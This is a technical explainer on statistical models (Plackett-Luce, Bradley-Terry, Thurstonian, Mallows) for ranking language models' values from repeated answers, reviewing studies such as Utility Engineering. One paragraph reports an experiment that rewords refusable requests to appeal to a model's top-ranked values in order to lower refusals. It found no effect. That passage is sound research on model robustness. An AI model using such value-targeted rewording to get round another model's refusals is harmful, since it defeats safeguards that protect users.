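With less regular data, the two versions can rank the values differently. In an earlier example, 12 answers were HCF and eight were CFH. The top-down fit ranks care first and gives honesty only a 38% chance of ranking above it, although honesty beats care in 60% of the answers. The bottom-up fit ranks honesty first, with a 56% chance of beating care. The fits disagree because honesty is first in some answers and last in others, while care is never last. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, notes that the Plackett-Luce formula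 is mathematically the same as one from Cox's proportional hazards model, a standard model of survival times, and shares that model's restrictive assumption. Nagpal therefore expects it to misjudge preferences on polarising subjects.

The direction also matters for real data. *Choosing to Rank* describes a widely used set of sushi rankings whose documentation originally gave the wrong direction, so people who relied on it fitted their models backwards. Even with the direction corrected, models that built the rankings from the bottom up fitted slightly better.

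To test the assumption on a language model, a researcher could ask for the most important value first in half of the calls and the least important first in the other half, with the same wordings and balanced list orders. The first check is whether both halves reflect the same distribution of rankings. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, prove an identity that holds for any such distribution, whether or not it follows a Plackett-Luce model. For three values x, y and z,

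P(x is last) = 1 − P(x above y) − P(x above z) + P(x is first).

With the top-down strengths for honesty, care and fairness, the identity predicts that honesty is last in 6% of answers, care in 28% and fairness in 66%. If the model names honesty as least important far more often than that, the two questions elicit different preferences, or the model sometimes misreads the direction of the question.

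If the two halves agree, the researcher can pool them and compare the top-down and bottom-up fits. At most one of these fits can be exactly right, unless all the values are equally strong. Alternatively, each half might fit a Plackett-Luce model in the order in which the language model wrote the list. By Luce's result, the two halves would then have different distributions of rankings, and the researcher would have to report a separate ordering for each question.

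### Lopsided pairs and inferred preferences

In a Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. The odds of honesty over care equal the odds of honesty over autonomy times the odds of autonomy over care. This lets a researcher estimate pairs that the language model never compared, but when the comparisons in the chain are nearly unanimous, a single answer can change the estimate a lot. In the invented data, honesty beats care 75% of the time when the two are compared directly, and each beats autonomy 19 to 1. Without the direct comparison, the chain would give odds of 19 × 1/19 = 1, an even split between honesty and care. If one more of the 20 answers comparing honesty with autonomy had favored autonomy, the odds would be 9 (18 to 2) times 1/19, and honesty would appear to beat care only 32% of the time.

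Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) analyse this problem in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. In their example, option k beats option j with probability 0.02. If option i beats k with probability 0.9801, the model implies that i beats j about half the time. Raising the probability that i beats k to 0.9999 raises the implied probability that i beats j to 0.995 (the paper gives 0.96, which does not follow from its formula). They prove that this sensitivity can grow without limit as preference probabilities approach 0 or 1.

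They also prove that Plackett-Luce models of three or more items are less sensitive by their measure, and suggest collecting longer rankings. But that measure applies to the probability of one complete ranking, which is usually small for a long list. Pair probabilities in the model still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so an inferred pair probability is just as sensitive. Longer rankings help mainly because they compare more pairs directly.

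To see whether trained language models behave similarly, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The training data preferred the first animal to the second 99% of the time, varied the preference between the second and third, and never compared the first with the third. Fairly small changes in the data could move the model's learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of the large shifts fell outside the regions that the theory predicts, and Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute this to existing biases in the model and difficulties in training. The experiment concerns how preferences form in training, but the same algebra applies to measuring them. A claim that depends on a particular pair of values is therefore best tested by comparing that pair directly.

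### Ranking 3,302 values

The largest study of this kind on values was posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, by a researcher who signs as Tim. It infers values from ordinary answers, without asking for a ranking. The data come from *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), whose 43,960 questions each set two values against each other. The questions draw on 3,302 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automated grader scored how strongly each answer expressed each of the two values. For example, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to explain how to recover deleted files for a criminal investigation, its answer scored 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing".

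Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model for each language model. Many questions deliberately favour one side, so the fit includes a bias term. Hunter describes a similar term for home advantage in sport:

P(i beats j when i has the advantage) = bγᵢ/(bγᵢ + γⱼ),

where b is the size of the advantage. The same term can correct for position in a paired choice. In the earlier example, the model picked care over fairness 75% of the time when care came first and 55% when it came second. Those figures give b = 1.57 and a strength ratio of 1.91, so care would win about 66% of the time with no position effect.

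To test the rankings, Tim fitted the model to a random 90% of the questions, predicted which value would win in the other 10%, and repeated this 50 times.

| Language model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.4% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| Grok-4 | 88.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the strengths contain real information about all five. A model with a stable ordering could still produce low figures. If the stronger value won 65% of the time on every question, even the true strengths would predict only 65% of the outcomes. The data are also sparse. Each value appears in about 27 questions on average, and the questions cover fewer than 1% of the possible pairs, so most of the ordering comes from chains of comparisons. Many labels also overlap, and merging the most similar ones only reduced the list to 2,940.

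The study then tested whether the strengths predict behaviour in longer conversations, using Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. In Petri, an AI agent converses with the model under test and a grader scores the conversation. Here, the grader gave each value a score from 1 to 10. Tim tested 20 pairs of values, four times each, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4. The value with the higher Bradley-Terry strength scored higher in Petri more often than expected by chance. The result was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its strengths were closer together. For example, the gap in log strength between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4, which correspond to win rates of about 85% and 99.9%. Predictions about which of two language models would favour a value more were correct for only some pairs of models.

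These results probably overstate how well the strengths would predict behaviour on a typical pair, because the study chose pairs with large predicted differences and only from models with high held-out accuracy. Tim also warns that the Bradley-Terry model assumes preferences are transitive and do not depend on context, and that a language model's values may not meet either condition.

In a final experiment, Tim wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to appeal to values that each model ranked highly. Across all the models, the rewording did not reduce refusals, even with further examples written by Claude. The one exception was Grok-4 on the Claude-written requests (p = 0.02), which Tim notes could be chance. Tim suggests that training may give models something like fixed rules about refusal, which override their other preferences.

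## What does the Thurstonian model assume?

The Thurstonian model assumes that each value gets a new score for every answer, drawn from that value's own normal distribution (the bell curve). These scores are called random utilities. The answer lists the values from the highest score to the lowest, and the latent ordering is the order of their mean scores.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times and does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical level, and called the standard deviation of these fluctuations its discriminal dispersion. He meant the law primarily for one observer who judges every pair many times, which is much like sending the same prompt to one language model repeatedly.

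### From scores to win rates

Suppose care's score has mean μC and standard deviation σC, and fairness's has mean μF and standard deviation σF. Care ranks higher when the difference between the two scores is positive. If the scores are independent, this difference is also normal, with mean μC − μF and variance σC² + σF², so

P(care above fairness) = Φ((μC − μF)/√(σC² + σF²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

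In the equal-variance version, which Thurstone called Case V, the denominator is the same for every pair. If we use it as the unit of measurement, the probability that care beats fairness is Φ(μC − μF). Care beats fairness in 65% of the 20 invented answers, and Φ(0.385) = 0.65, so this pair alone puts care 0.385 units above fairness.

The six gaps found in this way are not quite consistent. Honesty is 0.674 above care and care is 1.645 above autonomy, which would put honesty 2.319 above autonomy, but the gap found for that pair is only 1.645. The least-squares solution gives each value the average of its gaps to all four values, counting the gap to itself as zero. For honesty this is (0 + 0.674 + 1.036 + 1.645)/4 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.34 for care, −0.10 for fairness and −1.08 for autonomy.

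| Pair | Observed share | Gap from this pair alone | Gap between fitted means | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above care | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Honesty above fairness | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Honesty above autonomy | 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| Care above fairness | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Care above autonomy | 0.95 | 1.64 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Fairness above autonomy | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

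The order is HCFA again. As in the Bradley-Terry model, one answer can greatly change the estimated gap for a lopsided pair. If honesty had beaten autonomy 18 times instead of 19, the gap between them would have been 1.28, and with 20 wins it would have been infinite. Thurstone therefore recommended giving such pairs less weight, and maximum-likelihood fitting does so automatically.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) treats the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models as members of one family, in which the win probability depends only on the difference between two utilities. Normally distributed scores give Thurstone's formula, and scores with a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, give Bradley-Terry's. When a language model picks one of two tokens, the softmax formula gives the Bradley-Terry curve exactly, so for a single prompt the normal curve is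 an approximation. The two curves have nearly the same shape except when one option almost always wins. For full rankings, the symmetry of the normal distribution is an advantage. Reversing every ranking only changes the signs of the means, so the Thurstonian model avoids the direction problem of the Plackett-Luce model.

Researchers still use the equal-variance version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits it to 12,500 paired choices among 500 concepts, taken from the language model's token probabilities. To measure uncertainty, it resamples the items 1,000 times and refits the Thurstonian model each time.

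### What the data cannot identify

Adding 5 to every mean doesn't change any comparison probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation doesn't change the probabilities either. A utility of 0.84 for honesty therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does a negative utility for autonomy.

A less obvious gap is that the scores may be correlated. If two scores have correlation r, the variance of their difference is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. Thurstone pointed out that giving every pair its own r adds an unknown for every observed share, so the equations can never be solved. More data would not help, as one of his examples shows. A judge in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both specimens. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so rankings carry no information about such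 moods, however strong they are.

The variance of the difference between two scores can be estimated, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains, but not the separate variances and correlation that produce it. For the invented data, independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.19, 0.48, −0.14 and −1.53 give exactly the same probabilities for all 24 rankings as scores with the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.5 and means of 0.84, 0.34, −0.10 and −1.08. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, give a formula for generating such alternatives and show that a model with free variances and correlations needs n + 2 arbitrary constraints for n items.

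Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* (2005), give an example about the same size as the invented one. They asked 57 Spanish psychology students to rank four career areas. The equal-variance model with independent scores fitted well, and more complicated versions did no better. With industrial psychology fixed at 0, the estimated means were 0.99 for clinical, 0.30 for educational and −1.01 for academic work. They then constructed a model with correlated preferences that fitted exactly as well, so the good fit of the first model did not show that the preferences were independent. For the same reason, a good fit would not show that a language model's preferences for honesty and care rise and fall together.

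### A separate variance for each item

Thurstone warned against assuming equal variances without a test. Another of his papers, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three specimens, A, B and C, each with a dispersion one and a half times that of the one before. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B equally often, but the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B.

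Thurstone's Case III gives each item its own variance but keeps the scores independent. A high variance can represent a value that a language model sometimes ranks first and sometimes last. In an earlier example, 12 answers were HCF and eight were CFH, and one direction of the Plackett-Luce model ranked honesty first while the other ranked care first. Case III reproduces these data almost exactly. Care and fairness have nearly constant scores, with care slightly higher, while honesty's score varies widely around a higher mean, so honesty comes first 60% of the time and last 40%.

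With normal scores, the item with the higher mean wins more than half of its comparisons, whatever the variances, so separate variances cannot produce a cycle in the true majority preferences. They do affect how often the higher-mean item wins and how often each item ranks first. An item with a middling mean and a large variance may rank first surprisingly often.

For four items, Case III has three free means and three free variances, as many unknowns as there are pairwise shares. It still cannot match all six shares in the invented data exactly. In those data, honesty and care each beat autonomy in 95% of answers, although honesty usually beats care. To match those three shares, honesty's variance has to be at least three and a half times care's. But this result depends on a single answer, the reversed AFCH, which is the only one where autonomy beats either of them and may come from a misread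 scale.

### Why full rankings need simulation

The ranking HCFA appears when honesty's score exceeds care's, care's exceeds fairness's and fairness's exceeds autonomy's. Its probability is about 30%, calculated by numerically integrating over all combinations of scores in that order, using the fitted means. Multiplying the three fitted shares, 0.69 × 0.67 × 0.84, gives 39% instead because it treats the three comparisons as independent. They are not, since a high score for care makes it more likely that care beats fairness and less likely that honesty beats care.

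The Plackett-Luce probability of a ranking is a product of fractions, but the Thurstonian probability is an integral that generally can't be reduced to such a product. The integral's dimension is one less than the number of items, so it is easy to compute for four values and difficult for 16. The simplest method is to draw a set of scores many times, sort each set and count how often the ranking appears. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for HCFA has a standard error of about half a percentage point. A particular ranking of 16 values would almost never appear, so longer lists need simulation methods that favour draws in the right order. *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (2014) compares two of these methods on rankings of ten items. The standard one, GHK, occasionally produced extreme estimates that biased the result. A particle filter, which repeatedly discards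 unpromising draws and copies promising ones, gave less variable estimates.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt avoid the integral by converting each ranking into its paired comparisons. They estimate the correlations between the comparisons, then fit the means and variances to those correlations. This takes seconds in standard software. Many studies of language models avoid the problem by collecting only paired choices.

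### *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the method that later studies of language models have copied. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, with every pair in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. The language models all date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

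Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so a program chose the pairs in rounds:

1. Select random pairs so that every outcome appears equally often, collect the model's choices and fit the utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet used, find those whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
3. Collect choices for a batch of these pairs, adding random pairs if there are too few.
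4. Refit the utilities and repeat.

This was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random. Many pairs still depend on indirect evidence, which can produce odd results. One critic who reran the code found cases where the estimates ranked $10 above $10,000. One of the researchers replied that money amounts usually came out in the right order when the program compared every pair, and that some swaps are expected with noisy data.

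Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by using the utilities to predict preferences between pairs of outcomes left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with the models' general ability. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if a coin flip decided each preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and topic, accuracy on held-out pairs averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%.

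Mazeika and colleagues checked the robustness of their results on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed punctuation and spelling, reworded the question, replaced the labels "A" and "B", and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. The mean utilities from these versions correlated strongly. The correlation across temperatures was above 0.99. The number of samples per prompt mattered somewhat more than temperature, at least for GPT-4o.

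These correlations support the broad ordering but are weak evidence about close pairs. If two sets of utilities correlate at 0.99, a typical outcome's utility still differs by about 0.14 standard deviations between them. With 500 normally distributed outcomes, that is a shift of about 28 places near the middle of the list. A correlation is also unaffected by stretching the scale, which is the main effect of temperature on paired choices. The temperature check therefore shows that the outcomes keep roughly the same order, but not how often the model would choose the higher-utility outcome in a pair.

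### What a good fit proves

High held-out accuracy shows that one ordering can predict most of a model's choices, including choices not used to estimate it. That rules out answers made up independently for each pair. High accuracy shows more when the pairs are difficult than when they are easy, as with a kayak and an asteroid strike.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1, using 144 German-language descriptions of how an AI might teach. The study compared each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five in each order. Only 22 of 10,000 random triples formed cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.8% of the pairs. Accessibility for visually impaired learners had the highest utility, and portraying Western culture as superior had the lowest. GPT-5.1 also strongly favoured attention to learners' emotions, which had split a panel of experts.

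However, the 144 scenarios came in threes: one that followed an educational principle, one neutral and one that violated it. If GPT-5.1 always preferred following a principle to neutrality and neutrality to a violation, even across different principles, a utility with just three levels would predict about 84% of its choices. It would get all the pairs from different levels right, which are 67% of the total, and half of the others by guessing. The finer ordering of educational values may therefore account for only a small part of the 92.8% accuracy. Moreover, the study measured this accuracy on the same choices it used to fit the utilities.

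Low cycle rates have a similar limitation, because they partly reflect how decisive a model is. With the fitted means for honesty, care and fairness, asking about each of the three pairs once would produce a cycle about one time in six, even though the means have a clear order. If the means were further apart, cycles would almost disappear. A drop in the cycle rate can therefore come from stronger preferences, fewer contradictions or both.

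Accuracy also depends only on which item wins, so a model can score well while its errors follow a pattern. Makur and Singh developed a formal test for this, which measures how far the observed win rates are from the closest rates that the chosen Thurstone-type model can produce. When the data cover all pairs, the smallest detectable departure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of comparisons per pair, so quadrupling k halves that departure.

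Chawla and colleagues ran a related test on seven open models and rejected a single noisy ordering in nearly all cases. They tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the condition on majorities that also rules out cycles. The violations remained significant when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately. One model, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

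This result is less direct evidence against the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted than it may seem. Strong stochastic transitivity must hold when the variances are equal, but it can fail when they differ, as in the example of 12 and eight answers. Cycles are stronger evidence against the model, because no Thurstonian model allows them in the true win rates. Chawla and colleagues also found that a mixture of up to five orderings predicted left-out pairs at least as well as one ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. Half-lives have a correct order, so several orderings in the data can reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values. Gemma 4 31B was the only one of the seven models that needed just one ordering for the moral dilemmas.

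So one ordering can predict about 94% of choices and still be systematically wrong about the rest. Ajayi and colleagues' graded statements show similar inconsistencies on a smaller scale.

Even a perfect fit would not show where the ordering comes from. A model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant they sound, or by how most people would rank them, would fit just as well as one with preferences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence, and found that simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations could predict its utilities, with better predictions for larger models. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Both results make it less likely that the utilities are an artefact of choosing between "A" and "B". Critics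 point out that the open-ended choices had no real consequences and that a model can easily recognise a hypothetical question.

### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split. The researchers argue that this split is correct because models have learned to express indifference by choosing a fixed letter when the prompt does not allow a neutral answer.

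They give two pieces of evidence. First, across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged choices predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. Second, when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. It gave the same letter in both orders only between those amounts, where a model that valued both options would be close to indifferent.

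Critics object that if the order of the options often decides the answer, the preferences must be weak and easily overridden by heuristics, so the experiment may not measure what it is supposed to. Defenders reply that a Thurstonian model already allows for variation in utilities, and that order effects are another source of that variation. They add that these effects become rarer as language models get larger.

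The reply is only partly right. Thurstonian noise is drawn afresh for each answer, whereas position is a known feature of the prompt that pushes every answer in the same direction. Makur and Singh name home advantage in sport as an effect that these models struggle to represent. The remedy is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, a bias term, here a constant b for the first position:

P(first option chosen) = Φ(μ of first − μ of second + b).

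This formula also explains the car example without assuming that the language model has a strategy for expressing indifference. If b is large, the first option wins whenever the gap between the utilities is small, and the better option wins in both orders once the gap is large enough. Averaging would improve the fit here too, because it removes most of the effect of b. So neither the car example nor the improved fit can distinguish indifference from a bias that overrides mild preferences.

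Averaging over both orders keeps the position effect from creating a false preference, but it can hide a real one when two values have close means. Suppose care's mean is 0.5 above fairness's, which would give care 69% of choices without a position effect, and a position effect of b = 3 favors the first option. The language model then picks care almost every time when care is first and in only 0.6% of answers when it is second. The average is 50.3%, which looks like indifference. Estimating b along with the means is better, provided that some answers go against the position effect.

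Token probabilities would allow a more direct test. If the bias is constant, the log odds of choosing the money should rise steadily in both orders as the sum offered against the car rises from $1,000 to $10,000. If the model uses a separate strategy when it is indifferent, the log odds should hardly change over some range of amounts.

Newer models probably also often choose the same letter whichever option it labels. In Autenrieth's data, 1,018 pairs split five to five. If GPT-5.1 had been choosing at random between the options in those pairs, about 3,100 other pairs should have shown splits such as six to four or seven to three. Only 1,672 pairs had any split other than five to five or ten to zero, so many of the even splits probably came from choosing the same letter every time. Autenrieth, following Mazeika and colleagues, interprets the even splits as indifference.

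Researchers can also look for indifference by offering a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their values, the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested *Utility Engineering*'s widely discussed result that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but again produced a hierarchy of countries when it did not.

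The neutral answers do not establish that GPT-4o is indifferent. Its developers may have trained it to avoid ranking human lives, so it could answer neutrally while still leaning one way. A study that reports forced choices should therefore also report the share of neutral answers for the same pairs and the win rates in each order.

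## Which of the three models fits repeated rankings best?

All three models give the order HCFA for the 20 invented answers, as the consensus rules did. They differ in how far apart they place the values, and they suit different kinds of data.

| | Mallows | Plackett-Luce | Thurstonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Central ranking and φ | A strength for each item | A mean score for each item, with optional variances |
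| Free numbers for n items | 1, plus the central ranking | n − 1 | n − 1, or 2n − 2 with separate variances |
| Near-ties | Same margin for all neighbours | Similar strengths | Similar means |
| Rankings of a subset | Sum over all compatible full rankings | Same formula, same strengths | Same method, fewer scores |
| Unequal item noise | No | No | Yes, with separate variances |
| Computing cost | Low for short lists | Low | Low for paired choices, high for long rankings |

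The row on subsets matters when a list is too long to rank in one call. If fairness is the only item left out, a ranking of honesty, care and autonomy is compatible with four full rankings, one for each place fairness could take. A Mallows fit has to add up the probabilities of all four. When many items are missing, there are too many rankings to add up, so programs use simulation.

| Pair | Observed share | Mallows | Plackett-Luce | Thurstonian |
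|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above care | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Honesty above fairness | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Honesty above autonomy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Care above fairness | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Care above autonomy | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Fairness above autonomy | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

On average, the Mallows shares differ from the observed ones by about 5 percentage points, the Plackett-Luce shares by 2 and the equal-variance Thurstonian shares by 3. The Mallows model has only one adjustable number besides its central ranking, so a looser fit is expected. The gap between the other two is little evidence that Plackett-Luce fits better, partly because they were fitted by different methods.

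A researcher who only wants the order could use any of the three models. The choice matters more for a claim about how strongly the language model prefers care to fairness, since the estimates range from 67% to 76%. The Mallows model can also overstate how certain the order is, because it assumes equal margins.

Simulations in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, which infers the order in which signs of disease appear, suggest that using the wrong model makes the estimated order modestly less accurate. When a Bradley-Terry model generated the data, the estimated order differed from the true one on about 15% of pairs with a Bradley-Terry prior and 19% with a Mallows prior. When a Mallows model generated the data, the figures were 23% and 19%, respectively.

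### Plackett-Luce as a random utility model

When each value's score is the logarithm of its strength plus Gumbel noise, comparing two values by score gives the Bradley-Terry model, and ranking all of them gives exactly the Plackett-Luce model.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives the Plackett-Luce formula by converting the scores into waiting times. For a value with strength γ, e^(−score) has the same distribution as the wait for a random event that occurs at rate γ, and the highest score corresponds to the shortest wait. Honesty's event therefore comes first with probability γH/(γH + γC + γF + γA). The waits are memoryless, so after the first event, the remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start. The same calculation for the remaining values then gives the next factor in the formula.

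Earlier researchers had found this connection. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) proved that if every item has independent noise of the same shape, only Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose among three items as well as two. When people choose only between pairs, other distributions can give the same predictions as Gumbel noise.

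The equal-variance Thurstonian model, which assumes normal noise, makes nearly the same predictions for pairs as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose honesty beats care 75% of the time and care beats fairness 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that honesty beats fairness in 84.8% of choices. The Thurstonian model adds the gaps between the values and predicts 85.5%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, it would take roughly 9,000 choices between honesty and fairness for that difference to equal two standard errors.

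Asking for rankings from worst to best instead of best to worst can change the probabilities under the Plackett-Luce model but not under the equal-variance Thurstonian model, which gives another way to tell them apart. *Generalized Thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) traced this to the slight asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. In a computer search for three items, the probability of a ranking never changed by more than 0.05, which Yellott considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. With a language model, about a thousand answers in each direction could reveal a difference of that size.

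### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let p(i,j) be the probability that item i ranks above item j, and suppose that p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least one half too, which rules out majority cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least as large as the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k).

The Mallows model with Kendall distance, the Plackett-Luce model and the equal-variance Thurstonian model all impose the strong condition. A Thurstonian model with separate variances imposes the weak condition and an intermediate one, moderate transitivity, but not the strong one. Moderate transitivity requires p(i,k) to be at least the smaller of p(i,j) and p(j,k). He and Natenzon (2023) show that it holds even when the normal scores are correlated. A true majority cycle therefore counts against every model in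 the table.

Most tests assume transitivity and look for violations, so a small sample passes easily. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that requires evidence for transitivity instead. It measures how much the log-likelihood of the data falls when the pair probabilities are moved to the nearest values that violate weak stochastic transitivity. If twice that drop exceeds 4.23, the test supports transitivity at the 5% level.

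The test assumes independent comparisons, so suppose the pair counts in the running example came from 20 separate paired choices per pair. In the nearest violation of transitivity, care would do at least as well as honesty, and fairness at least as well as care, but honesty would still beat fairness. Twice the loss is then 5.2 for the first pair plus 1.8 for the second, about 7.1, so the data support a transitive order. However, the threshold is a large-sample approximation, and Toyoda's simulations start at 100 comparisons per pair. The result also does not establish that care beats fairness, because honesty is above both and either order of the two would be transitive.

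### Checking a model against new answers

The best general test is held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model assigns to rankings that were not used to fit it. With 20 wordings, a researcher can fit each model to the rankings from 16, average the log probabilities of the rankings from the other four, and repeat with a different four until each wording has been left out once. Leaving out single rankings at random would be too easy a test, because the fitting data would still contain other rankings from the same prompts.

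A rare answer can dominate this score. The Mallows model gives AFCH a probability of about 1 in 14,000 when fitted to the other 19 invented answers, and the Plackett-Luce model gives it about 1 in 9,000. Under either model, this one answer lowers the total log probability as much as about a dozen HCFA answers. If autonomy had come last in every answer used for fitting, an unregularised Plackett-Luce model would give AFCH a probability of zero and lose the comparison because of that one answer. Extreme answers therefore need checking before the models are compared.

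Held-out likelihood shows which of the three models predicts best, but even that model may fit poorly. To look for specific failures, the researcher draws 1,000 artificial sets of answers from the fitted model, each as large as the real set, and checks whether the real pair shares and distances fall within the simulated range. In the running example, the Mallows model passes on the pair share for care and fairness but fails on distances, because an exact reversal is so rare under the model. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) recommends checking all the pair shares, and found that a model with normal noise reproduced them better than Mallows and Plackett-Luce models on several sets of human judgments.

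For paired choices, it is useful to simulate the number of cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* compares the observed number with the numbers produced by coin flips and by a fitted Bradley-Terry model, using the same pairs and numbers of comparisons. If there are far fewer cycles than coin flips produce, the choices have some order. If there are far more than the Bradley-Terry model produces, sampling noise around one set of strengths cannot explain the choices. Chawla and colleagues use a less restrictive comparison that lets the win probability be any increasing function of the gap between two items' average win rates, so the model cannot fail because of a poorly chosen curve.

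### When answers come from more than one mode

In a mixture model, each answer comes from one of several modes, each with its own ordering and share of the answers. A standard fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the modes and computes the probability that each answer came from each one. It then refits every mode with the answers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The result can depend on the first guess, so researchers run the method from several starting points.

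The reversed ranking AFCH shows when a mixture helps. The fitted Mallows model gives it a probability of about 0.0003 and the Plackett-Luce model about 0.0004, so changing models does not explain it. Suppose instead that a small share of answers list the values from least to most important but otherwise follow the same distribution. This adds one free number, the share of reversed answers. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit:

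| Model | Free numbers | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows | 1, plus the centre | −42.9 |
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | −39.7 |
| Mallows with some reversed answers | 2, plus the centre | −38.8 |
| Plackett-Luce with some reversed answers | 4 | −36.1 |

Allowing for reversals improves the Mallows fit more than switching to Plackett-Luce does, and it adds fewer parameters. An estimated 5% of answers are reversed. Random answering is a weaker explanation for the AFCH answers, because only one in 24 random answers would be AFCH, compared with about half of reversed ones.

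The improvement is somewhat overstated, since the idea of a reversal came from looking at the data. The likelihood also cannot distinguish a misread scale from a second mode in which the language model really puts autonomy first, because both would produce the same rankings. The saved text of the answer might show which occurred, for example if the list is introduced as running from least to most important. Otherwise, the researcher can collect new answers in which each rank is clearly labeled and check whether AFCH still appears.

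Ignoring a second mode can produce an ordering that neither mode has. In a mixture, each pair's share is the average of its shares in the modes, weighted by how common the modes are, as *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) sets out for both Mallows and Plackett-Luce mixtures. Suppose half of the answers come from a mode centred on HCFA and half from one centred on CHAF, and both nearly always put honesty and care above the other two:

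| Pair | First mode (HCFA) | Second mode (CHAF) | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty above care | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Fairness above autonomy | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |

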